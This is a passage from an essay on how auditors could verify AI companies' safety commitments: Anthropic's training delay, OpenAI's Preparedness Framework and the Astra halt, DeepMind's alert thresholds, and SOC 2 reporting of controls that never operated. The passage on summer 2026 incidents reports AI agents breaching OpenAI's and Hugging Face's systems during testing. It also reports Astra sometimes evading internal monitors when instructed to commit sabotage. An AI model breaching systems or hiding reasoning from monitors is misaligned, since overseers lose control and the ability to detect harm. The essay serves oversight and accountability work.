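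The auditor should then find out how Anthropic used the computers instead. Suppose Anthropic had reserved 100,000 chips for the run, or 4.2 million chip-days over six weeks. If 2.8 million went to later-stage training of existing models, 0.6 million to safety research and 0.3 million to maintenance and idle time, the auditor still has 0.5 million to trace. The auditor should search by the size of each job rather than its name, because a team could continue pretraining an older model, or call a large run an experiment, and get much the same result as the delayed run. Later-stage training would not violate the company's commitment, since the delay covers only pretraining, but the more of it there was, the less Anthropic gave up by delaying.

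Anthropic's roadmap sets January 1, 2027, as the target for central records of all its critical AI development work. Most of the delay will be over by then, so an auditor would want the company to preserve its job logs from November and December.

The auditor should examine the restart most closely. Amodei promises to extend the delay if "we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves open who "we" are and what would satisfy them. Before staff see the final results, the auditor should obtain the criteria for restarting and the names of everyone who can approve a restart or waive a criterion. A waiver may be justified if a criterion turns out to be badly chosen. But the auditor should report a finding if Anthropic restarts with criteria unmet and no record of who accepted that.

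### The 14-day wait

Unlike a control that operates only when something goes wrong, the 14-day wait should start every time a new model advances the frontier. After a year or two, an auditor should have several completed waits to compare with the rule, which is how auditors ordinarily test operating effectiveness.

For each wait, the auditor could search the access logs from the 14 days after training ended for any use of the model by capabilities teams. They could also use a capabilities researcher's computer on day five to ask the model to help design a training experiment, and if it does, the control has failed.

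The sample will be small for some time. If Anthropic trains six qualifying models in a year and the auditor finds no breach, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39% per wait, at 95% confidence. Bringing that upper limit below 10% would take 29 waits without a breach. Checking thousands of requests within each wait makes a breach easier to find, but those requests are not independent tests, because one wrong permission could give everybody access to the model.

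The wording also allows a company to comply with little delay. The wait starts after training, so a team might use an unfinished version of the model before then. Whether a model "advances the frontier" is a matter of judgement, and a company that improved its models in small steps could decide that none of them qualified, which would make the wait another control that is never triggered. An auditor should therefore examine the models that did not start a wait as well as those that did. Anthropic has not yet written the rule into its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose current version dates from July, although Amodei hopes to formalise the voluntary measures over time.

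Critics have mostly objected to the length of the wait. Amodei himself suggests that a law should impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of models, an assumption he considers optimistic. At 14 days per generation, the waits would then add 84 days in total.

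Lifland is more favourable. Using its model, his group estimates that a 14-day wait, maintained throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. He also sees value in practising the technique. For an auditor, the practice may well be worth more than the delay. Staff have to recognise a qualifying model, tell the right teams, block access and later restore it, which covers much of what a larger halt would require. A clean record would still show only that Anthropic keeps a promise to wait two weeks at a time, and a pause with no fixed end would be a much harder test.

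### Evaluators inside the company

An annual reviewer would struggle to check most of this, because the review covers only the policy's procedures and the policy has no procedure for a voluntary delay. The reviewer may also arrive months later and have to rely on whatever records staff happened to keep.

Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch models in training, follow decisions about them, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. METR has six people at Anthropic with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

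METR had this access by mid-October, before the training delay began. Its staff may have been able to see the original schedule and speak to the people who changed it. They could also watch the restart in January and measure Anthropic's pace again in the spring to see whether the delay had slowed the company. SecureBio could judge whether the classifiers now stop people from getting help with biological weapons, and Accenture's work already includes testing safeguards.

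*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, makes the general case for this kind of access. It argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model, such as how a company responds to worrying behaviour, as on the model itself, and that an outsider who tests only the finished model misses them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Anthropic's account of the training delay would suit this method well because it gives a date, a duration and a reason, and denies that any incident was involved.

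Evaluators may not be able to publish everything they see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions. But an audit of the delay would depend on computing and training information, which Anthropic names as examples of what it may need to keep confidential, so the public might get METR's conclusions without the figures behind them.

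Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't revoke. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. These are strong objections to relying on embedded evaluators to force a halt. But finding out whether a halt took place requires access and the freedom to publish more than it requires authority, although evaluators who fear losing their access may soften what they write.

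Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence. It has also promised to publish, by January 15, 2027, either a policy framework for targeting the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one. Outsiders should get a document either way, so they will notice if Anthropic publishes neither. The framework will offer policymakers options, but it need not commit Anthropic to slowing down.

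In his essay, Amodei favours a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. CyberScoop reports that he suggested letting a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. This would be a committed halt, and employees of the company that built a model would no longer decide whether it had crossed the threshold.

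## Escalation and halt rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, employees still make that decision, under a written halt rule. In August 2026 they slowed work on a model called Astra because it might have reached the level at which the rule applies. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's framework required the slowdown, which makes it closer to a committed halt than Anthropic's training delay in November. Google DeepMind has built its framework around warnings that should go off before a model becomes dangerous.

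### From the first test to the board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly adds to existing ways of causing severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI may not release a High model without adequate safeguards, and a Critical model needs them even during development.

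When a model may be good at hacking, OpenAI staff first run automated tests. For each test, they have chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a given capability level. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has reached the level, or it can order a closer study, perhaps by outside experts. It is supposed to weigh all the evidence, so the test scores alone don't settle the decision.

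If the model has reached the level, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm and how well the protections work. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

The main text of the framework does not require the board committee's consent before a release, and it sets no deadline for telling the committee about one. If the committee receives its papers after a model is released, it can criticise the decision but not prevent it. For every High or Critical model, an auditor should compare the release date with the date the committee received its papers.

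The advisory group's recommendations should also be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible for most problems, but it favours continuing over a halt, which is about the most disruptive step the group could recommend. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High standard "super vague" and finds it unclear how much assurance would be enough. The standard the group applies is loose enough that two careful reviewers could follow every step and reach opposite recommendations.

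Competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions about safeguards in two ways. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must announce this publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. An auditor can easily look for such an announcement. The advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, but the framework doesn't require an announcement for that. An auditor would have to read the group's reasoning to find out how much a competitor's model affected its judgment.

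### The words that trigger a halt

A "tool-augmented" model (one that can use software tools) reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, "without human intervention", it "can identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (working attacks on flaws the software's makers don't know about) in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given "only a high level desired goal".

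Nearly every important word here needs a judgement.

| Words in the trigger | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| "tool-augmented" | Which tools the testers should provide |
| "functional" | Whether an attack must work reliably or once in 50 attempts |
| "all severity levels" | Whether one missing kind of flaw keeps the model below the line |
| "many" | Whether three systems are enough, or 30 |
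| "hardened" | How well protected a target has to be |
| "critical systems" | Whether a web browser counts, or only things like power grids |
| "without human intervention" | Whether a person may restart a model that gets stuck |
| "end-to-end" | Whether the model may start with access to the target's network |
| "novel" | Whether a new combination of known methods counts |
| "high level" | How much detail the goal may contain |

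The High level refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so the word "reasonably" is part of what separates a model that OpenAI may keep developing under ordinary controls from one that it may not.

In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI applied these words to Astra and announced that it was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, staff made a new test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during this test. Experts also tested it on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

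OpenAI could have argued that the threshold had not been crossed because a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, but it did not. This is evidence against the worry that a developer will always find a reason to call a threshold uncrossed. The evidence is modest because OpenAI already believed its safeguards were good enough for release, so declaring the threshold crossed no longer threatened to delay the launch.

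### What happened when the rule applied

At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this rule allows development to resume once OpenAI has written the specification. A separate requirement that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development still applies afterwards, but the people who decide whether OpenAI meets it also decide on releases.

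On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day, along with stricter controls, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal activities that did not yet meet those controls and let others continue. OpenAI made its formal finding on September 1, 26 days after the first judgement. It released the model two days later, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

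This was a partial halt, and whether it satisfied the rule depends on which date counts. If the rule applied from August 6, the auditor has to see either a Critical standard dated that early or an explanation of why some development of Astra continued without one. If it applied only from the formal finding, OpenAI may never have had to halt, since it considered its safeguards ready by then. On that reading, the company could reasonably argue that it acted sooner than the text required, but a less careful developer could keep working for weeks while it gathered evidence for a finding it already expected.

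As with Anthropic's release pause, the auditor would need to see that staff wrote the Critical standard before they judged Astra against it, rather than a list of the safeguards Astra happened to have. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the document on August 18, and its September 1 announcement still linked to the 2025 version. This does not breach a promise, because OpenAI had stated only an expectation, but an auditor should report it.

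The length of the delay is also uncertain because OpenAI gave no original release date for Astra. The release came 28 days after the first judgement, but final testing would have taken some of that time anyway.

Other parts of the framework have a longer record. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI described the extra safeguards and testing it was preparing. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it later put GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, at the same level. An auditor can examine the reports, recommendations and working safeguards from these releases.

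OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 after its own researchers raised concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The case is useful because staff objected and the release stopped, and this is the step in an escalation path that rank and pressure most easily disrupt. An auditor could trace the objection from the first message to the decision and count how many people had to repeat it.

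There is no public record of a Critical finding in biology or self-improvement, of OpenAI lowering its requirements because of a competitor, or of the board's committee overturning a release. These controls remain dormant. The auditor could test the committee with a tabletop exercise in which leadership wants to release a model against the advisory group's advice and the committee has one evening to respond.

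### Warnings set below the danger line

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built mainly around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protection. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the framework, it planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to alert staff before a model reached one of these levels. Version 2.0 added a specific "alert threshold" for these tests. The latest version, 3.1 (April 2026), adds "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

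A lower alert threshold helps an auditor because it triggers more often, but it also causes more false alarms. To use invented numbers, suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 points on some scale, and test results scatter around its true ability in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the alert is set at 100, a model that has just become dangerous has only a 50% chance of setting it off. If the alert is set at 80, the chance is about 98%, but a harmless model at 70 points also sets it off in 16% of tests, rather than about one in 740. A company that tests harmless models like this 50 times a year would get about eight false alarms a year, instead of one every 15 years. If two specialists spend a week on each, the false alarms would take up 16 weeks of expert work a year.

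A false alarm does less harm than missing a dangerous model, and it leaves a record of who received the alert, how long they took to respond and what they decided. The main harm is probably that repeated false alarms make staff less attentive. After investigating eight harmless alerts, they may close the ninth after only a glance. They may also ask for a higher threshold, so the auditor should check whether it changed after a run of false alarms.

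The alerts also provide little evidence of whether DeepMind would stop. Under version 1.0 of the framework, if a model reached the alert threshold before its protections were ready, Google DeepMind would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. More testing may be the right response to a noisy result, but it is much easier than a hold, and a company could respond to every alert this way for years without finding out whether it can stop a project. An auditor should count the responses of each kind and check whether anyone set a deadline for the further testing.

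The independent analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. More alerts will not fix this if the same few people receive them and dismiss them as false.

OpenAI's August 7 announcement worked much like an early warning, since the company acted when it could not rule out the danger, which it later confirmed. One case is not enough to tell how many false alarms OpenAI would tolerate before waiting for firmer evidence.

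### The incidents of summer 2026

Neither company designed its thresholds for models leaving their test environments and reaching real systems, as happened that summer. During testing, OpenAI's agents breached some of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI's Astra model was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had not placed the model responsible at the Critical level, so a company could have followed the Critical rule and still had the incident.

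For an auditor, these are real demands on incident escalation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the incident, the company paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which runs could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. This is good evidence that OpenAI can stop work across its research computers and restart it in stages. It is weaker evidence about the framework, because a breach prompted the first of these pauses, and the company cited both the breach and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down.

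Detection was the weak step because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, which it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It later tested the safeguards that protected its public products at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI therefore already had a control that would probably have worked, but had not applied it where the model was running. An auditor who tested only the public products would have missed this gap.

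Anthropic searched for such incidents after OpenAI's disclosure, Axios reports. The January incident that Anthropic found in August had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A company that relies on competitors' disclosures to prompt its searches will learn only about the kinds of failure that a competitor has already had and chosen to publish.

The speed of escalation is harder to judge. OpenAI made a public statement less than a day after reaching its judgement about Astra, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's August 18 statement omits when staff first noticed it and when leadership and the board's committee heard. OpenAI promised a technical report, but an auditor would still need the original alerts and messages, because a later account tends to make the order of events look tidier than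 it was.

OpenAI has since made its escalation rule much more specific. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the run.

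The rule is well designed because doubt leads to a pause. If everything works, about an hour passes between detection and the halt, though the model may have been active for longer beforehand. The auditor could plant a harmless imitation of a serious alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, without telling the teams on call, and time each step. For real alerts, the auditor should look for cases in which the 30 minutes ran out and the activity continued. The research team helps decide, and its own work may be what would stop.

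Because a planted alert skips detection, the monitors need a separate test. They rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In the system card, OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to commit certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. The company also found that Astra was less likely to break security restrictions. Still, an auditor should have testers try to get past the monitors with each new model, because a detection rate measured on an earlier model may not hold for one that is better at hiding its reasoning.

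### Whether OpenAI slows down when it should

In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the slowdown as the company keeping its word. He wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. In his three and a half years there, he had helped draft the framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarises his article in the *Atlantic*, in which he argues that OpenAI relies heavily on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, and that it sprints from one launch to the next without the care he believes is needed. He wants safeguards more like those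 in aviation and nuclear power. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

Both could be right about the facts. OpenAI did pause training and hold back models in August and September. But Robinson's complaint is about how the company normally works, and a few well-publicised pauses after a serious breach can't show that it is wrong. The cases that matter most are those where somebody wanted to slow down but the launch went ahead, and companies don't announce them.

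A register of launches would settle much of this. For each of the 12 launches that Robinson oversaw, and each one since, it would list the planned and actual release dates, the date staff finished safety tests, every request for more time or stronger safeguards, the advisory group's recommendation, and what leadership did. If staff asked for more time before nine launches, getting it eight times would make the company's reply look sound, while getting it once would make Robinson's account look much more credible. If nobody ever asked, the auditor would have to interview staff privately to find out whether they had no concerns or thought raising them was pointless.

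Most of this record should exist, because the framework commits OpenAI to documenting the reports sent to the advisory group and the group's decisions and reasoning. The register would not show whether OpenAI is as careful as an airline. To assess that, the auditor could count how many of the serious problems discovered after each launch would have been caught by a test available at the time. If another two weeks of testing would have caught most of them, the company released too early, even if nobody objected.

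Outside assessors might now be able to see some of these records at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, with protocols that cover discussions with employees and the publication of findings. OpenAI describes the assessors' task as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. That might not include reviewing past launch decisions, so they would probably have to ask for the advisory group's files.

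## Service audits that report a control as not having occurred

Auditors of ordinary software companies find dormant controls like OpenAI's every year, and they have standard wording for them. Before a business trusts a software company with its data, it often asks for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the rules for these audits, announced a certification in October 2026 that covers the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). If auditors use the same wording for AI, they may soon report on an AI company's escalation rules as they now report on a software company's rule about data breaches.

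### Design on one date, operation over a period

In a SOC 2 audit, a company describes its system and lists its controls, and the auditor compares them with the AICPA's criteria. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges only whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they operated effectively throughout a period, such as a year.

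METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which METR tests AI models, as of August 1, 2025. METR's security commitments include procedures for handling breaches and notifying people of them. The auditor concluded that METR's controls were designed well enough to meet these commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". The opinion gives some assurance to an AI company deciding whether to let METR test an unreleased model, but it doesn't show whether METR would notify the company of a breach in time.

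A Type 2 auditor can say more about a control that was triggered during the audit period. For Discourse's *CDCK 2026 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026), which covers a company that hosts online forums, the auditor read the tickets for a sample of the security incidents that staff had resolved during the period. The tickets are evidence that the control operated, though the sample left out any incident that was still open or that nobody had recorded.

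minware's *SOC 2 Type II Report* (2025) shows what happens when there is nothing to sample. The company makes software that measures engineers' productivity, and its auditor, CBIZ CPAs, examined the year to September 30, 2025. For at least nine controls, the auditor wrote "Control did not operate". No employee had left, so nobody had needed to remove a leaver's access. The company had discarded no equipment and dropped no vendors, and it had no security incidents on record. In each case the auditor read the written procedure, looked for some confirmation that the occasion had not arisen, and left the control's operation untested.

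A control not having occurred is an established category of audit finding. The AICPA's guide to SOC 2 audits has a paragraph on controls that did not need to operate, according to the bookseller World of Books' contents list. The AICPA's 2017 guide to SOC 1 audits, which concern financial reporting, has six paragraphs on the subject, according to pbookshop's contents list. That list also shows an appendix comparing the US standard with ISAE 3402, its international counterpart.

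### What the opinion covers

The minware auditor disclosed the untested controls in the long table of tests at the back of the report. The auditor also explained in the letter at the front, which busy customers are more likely to read, that it could not test how some controls worked because the company had no occasion to use them. Management made a similar statement in its signed assertion.

However, the letter and the assertion both list only one of the AICPA's criteria, which concerns erasing data from equipment before disposal. A customer who reads only the letter will learn that nobody tested how minware wipes old laptops, but not that nobody saw it handle a security incident. The auditor may have reasoned that other controls adequately covered the remaining criteria, but doesn't explain the choice in the letter.

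The evidence on incidents is weaker than the letter suggests. For the two criteria on responding to security incidents and recovering from them, the auditor relied on the same three controls: written procedures, a rule for handling reported incidents, and a yearly test. The handling rule never operated, and the yearly test was a tabletop exercise. The auditor therefore based its conclusion that minware could deal with an incident on documents and a discussion.

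The auditor still gives a clean opinion, concluding that the controls "operated effectively throughout the period", which can't be literally true of controls that never operated. An auditor who finds problems can modify the opinion. *Can You “Fail” a SOC 2 Examination?* (Welsh, 2022) explains that a qualified opinion covers limited problems, an adverse opinion covers pervasive ones, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to give an opinion. Auditors don't usually modify the opinion just because a control wasn't needed during the period. Spieler's *Attestation of non-occurrence*, a help page for customers of the compliance software company Strike Graph, assures them that such a control doesn't count as a failure or harm the report's conclusion.

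When an auditor reports that a control "did not operate", the company gets a clean opinion without anyone having seen the control work. It would be unfair to mark a company down for having had no breaches, but this result is very convenient for the company, so the auditor should want good evidence that there were none.

### What an empty list proves

The evidence is often weak. Spieler advises that for a Type 1 audit, a company can upload a text file stating that no incidents have occurred. For Type 2, the auditor will probably want a screenshot of the empty incident list. The screenshot shows that the company has somewhere to record incidents, but the list would also be empty if staff never used it.

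The minware auditor also inspected the company's list of security incidents to test a rule that staff must document reported security issues. Any issue that staff failed to document would be missing from the list, so the auditor was using the control's own output to show that nobody had needed it. For other controls, the auditor looked at recent monitoring alerts and the log of an attack-detection system. Comparing those with the incident list would have been a better test, but the report does not include that comparison among its tests of the incident control.

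For another of the nine controls, on changes to confidentiality agreements, the auditor asked the chief executive, who confirmed that the company had signed no recent agreements of that kind. But elsewhere the report records that the auditor inspected a confidentiality agreement signed by the year's only new employee. The discrepancy is probably harmless, because the control covers vendors and business partners rather than staff. Still, one document can easily contradict an executive's answer, so an auditor should look for such documents before accepting the answer.

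A claim that nothing occurred is also easy to copy. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a company that sells compliance software, of fabricating audit evidence and reports. deepdelver's *Delve* (2026) examined 259 leaked Type 2 reports and found that all of them described the incident control as untestable because there had been no incidents, in a sentence missing the same verb. All 259 also stated that the client had lost no customers. Delve denies the accusations and, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that its materials are standard templates.

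It is harder to believe that none of the 259 companies lost a customer than that none had a reported security incident. If each company had a 1% chance of a reported incident during its audit period, the chance that all 259 had none would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%, which is low but quite possible. If each had even a 10% chance of losing a customer, the chance that none did would be about one in 700 billion. An accounting firm could check its own work the same way by counting how often it reports that each control had no occasion to operate. The AICPA's peer reviewers, who inspect other firms' work, could do the same. Firms that do SOC 2 audits already get extra scrutiny in those reviews, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

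### Testing the design of a 24-hour rule

Suppose an AI company requires that severe misuse of its models be reported to the chief executive within 24 hours. It defines severe misuse as a model giving real help to someone trying to kill people or disable essential services. The company reports no such cases in the past year, so the auditor begins by testing only the control's design.

The auditor should first read the procedure closely, along with any documents it refers to. In the policy, the 24 hours start when staff confirm the misuse, but in the incident manual they start when the software detects it. If the software raises an alert at 6 p.m. on Friday, an analyst confirms it at 10 a.m. on Monday and the chief executive hears at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the delay is 23 hours under the policy and 87 under the manual. The manual also allows 12 hours to review an alert, 8 to rate its severity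 and 6 to tell the chief executive. These add up to 26 hours, so staff could meet each of these deadlines and still exceed the 24-hour limit.

The auditor then writes a person's name and a tool next to each step. "The safety team" is not enough, because the auditor needs to know which person will be contacted. Here, an analyst reviews alerts in a queue, her team leader rates them in a ticketing tool, and the head of safety phones the chief executive. The head of safety takes three weeks' leave every August and has no deputy to make that call.

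Next, the auditor interviews these people separately and gives each of them the same written case, without calling it severe. In the case, a customer asked a model for help with the control software of a water treatment plant, and the model gave some. The analyst would pass the case to her team leader and assume that he would phone the chief executive. The team leader would wait for the ticketing tool to page the head of safety. The head of safety has never received such a page and expects a call from the team leader. In a joint meeting, one of them would probably have corrected the others, and the auditor would have recorded a shared understanding that did not exist before the meeting.

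The ticketing tool is supposed to page the head of safety whenever someone rates a case "Severe", but its settings only allow ratings up to "High". Someone added "Severe" to the policy in March and nobody updated the tool, so the page can never go out.

Finally, the auditor looks for steps that are missing or that conflict with other rules. Under the company's legal policy, staff may discuss suspected crimes only with its lawyers. Severe misuse is nearly always a suspected crime, so an employee who follows one policy may have to break the other. Neither policy covers misuse reports from the cloud partner that also sells the model, and those go to a sales manager.

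This work might take an auditor only a few days and needs no incident, and it has already shown that the rule would probably fail. A SOC 2 auditor who read only the policy might have passed the design. The Cloud Security Alliance warned in 2022 that a company can't rely on generic templates for its controls and has to fit them to its own risks. An auditor's tests have to fit those risks too.

### Looking for cases that staff called something else

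The menu had no option for a severe case, so the auditor cannot tell from the empty record whether any occurred. The auditor has to search for cases that met the definition, whatever name staff recorded them under.

Suppose the company closed 6,000 accounts for misuse during the year and rated 240 of the cases "High". Before using this list, the auditor should check that it is complete. The minware auditor describes four ways to check data that a company supplies: inspect where it came from, inspect the query that produced it, compare it with the source, and look for suspicious gaps. If the case numbers jump from 4,117 to 4,131, the auditor should ask what happened to the 13 in between.

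The "High" cases deserve the most attention, because a severe case that staff underrated is probably among them. The auditor gives all 240 to three outside reviewers, who see the evidence and the definition but not the company's reasoning. For the other 5,760, it is better to pick out cases that mention weapons, power grids or water systems, and those that the company's lawyers handled, than to sample at random. If the auditor reads 300 random cases and finds no severe ones, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, which would mean about 57 missed cases.

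Some misuse never becomes a case at all, so the auditor also needs to look elsewhere:

- Chat messages may show staff discussing an alarming conversation that nobody entered in the ticketing tool.
- Requests from the police can reveal misuse that the company's software missed.
- Reports from customers, researchers and the cloud partner may have gone to a team that didn't know about the rule.
- Evaluation results show how much the software is likely to miss. If it catches 60% of severe misuse in the company's own tests, a single real case would have a 40% chance of never raising an alert.

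The auditor can estimate how many cases a search missed by running a second search of a different source. Suppose one team searches the tickets for serious cases and finds 12, while another searches chat messages and finds 10, of which 8 are the same. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12 cases, or two-thirds. If its 10 cases were also two-thirds of all serious cases, there were about 15 in total. The teams found 14 different cases between them, so they probably missed about one. This estimate is probably too low, because people are likely to chat about the same cases they write tickets about.

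Management will normally also sign a statement that no severe misuse occurred. Executives may check more carefully before they sign, and they will find it harder to change their story later, but the statement is close to worthless as evidence about this rule. The rule exists to tell the chief executive about severe misuse, so if it had failed, the chief executive wouldn't know about the misuse and would sign in good faith.

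### Two versions of the finding

Suppose the reviewers agree that 239 of the "High" cases were not severe and disagree about one, from May 9. An auditor who follows common practice, and relies on the empty list, might write:

> No exceptions noted. The control did not operate because no severe misuse occurred during the period.

The first sentence sounds like a pass. The second turns something the auditor read in a list into a fact about the world. A more useful version would be:

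> We did not see this control operate and give no opinion on whether it would work. Staff recorded no severe misuse in the year, but their ticketing tool has no "Severe" rating. We reviewed all 240 cases that staff rated "High", a selection of the other 5,760, and nine months of chat messages, as the company had deleted the other three months. Two of our three reviewers concluded that a case from May 9 met the company's definition of severe misuse. The chief executive learned of it nine days later. The design of the control is inadequate because the time limits for its steps add up to 26 hours, the head of safety has no deputy, and the legal policy conflicts with the rule. We recommend that the company correct these faults and then test the control without warning staff.

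This version lets the board decide whether the May 9 case was severe. If it was, the control was needed and failed, so the auditor should replace the finding with a worse one. Next year's auditor can check whether the company fixed the faults. Readers can also see what the auditor didn't examine, including the three months of deleted messages.

### What a sound design leaves open

If the company fixed everything on the list, the auditor could report that the design is sound, but would still know little about how the rule would work when triggered.

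One gap is speed. The auditor can use the documents to show that a deadline is impossible, as with the 26 hours, but not that people will meet a feasible one. The analyst may have 200 other alerts in her queue, and the head of safety may spend half a day checking the facts before contacting the chief executive.

Interviews are also a poor guide to how people behave when a lot of money is at stake. Nearly everyone will tell an auditor that they would report a severe case. Reporting is harder when the account belongs to the company's largest customer, the contract is about to come up for renewal, and the evidence is good but not conclusive. Asking whether anyone has lost a bonus or a promotion after raising a false alarm may reveal more than asking people what they would do.

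The largest gap in these interviews is probably that they don't test whether an analyst would recognise a real case. When auditors describe a case, they have already separated it from thousands of harmless conversations and put the important facts together. A real case would reach the analyst in pieces, perhaps as three dull questions from three accounts, and she may not realise that the rule applies even if she knows it perfectly.

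### Whether disclosure is enough

A SOC 2 auditor could reply that none of this is a problem as long as the report discloses it. Auditors can't cause a breach, and they shouldn't guess what would happen in one. They tell readers that they didn't test the control, and readers can draw their own conclusions. The minware report is restricted to people who understand internal controls and their limitations, so its readers should know what "did not operate" means.

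This is a reasonable defence for many of minware's controls. If a customer is worried about how the company wipes old laptops, it can ask for a demonstration, and not much is lost if nobody does. The defence works less well when the control exists for a rare disaster. The same sentence can appear in ten annual reports, and readers will know no more about the control after the tenth than after the first, although the company, its staff and its systems may have changed. Members of the public who would suffer from severe misuse of an AI model are also not among the readers, and they couldn't demand a test if they were.

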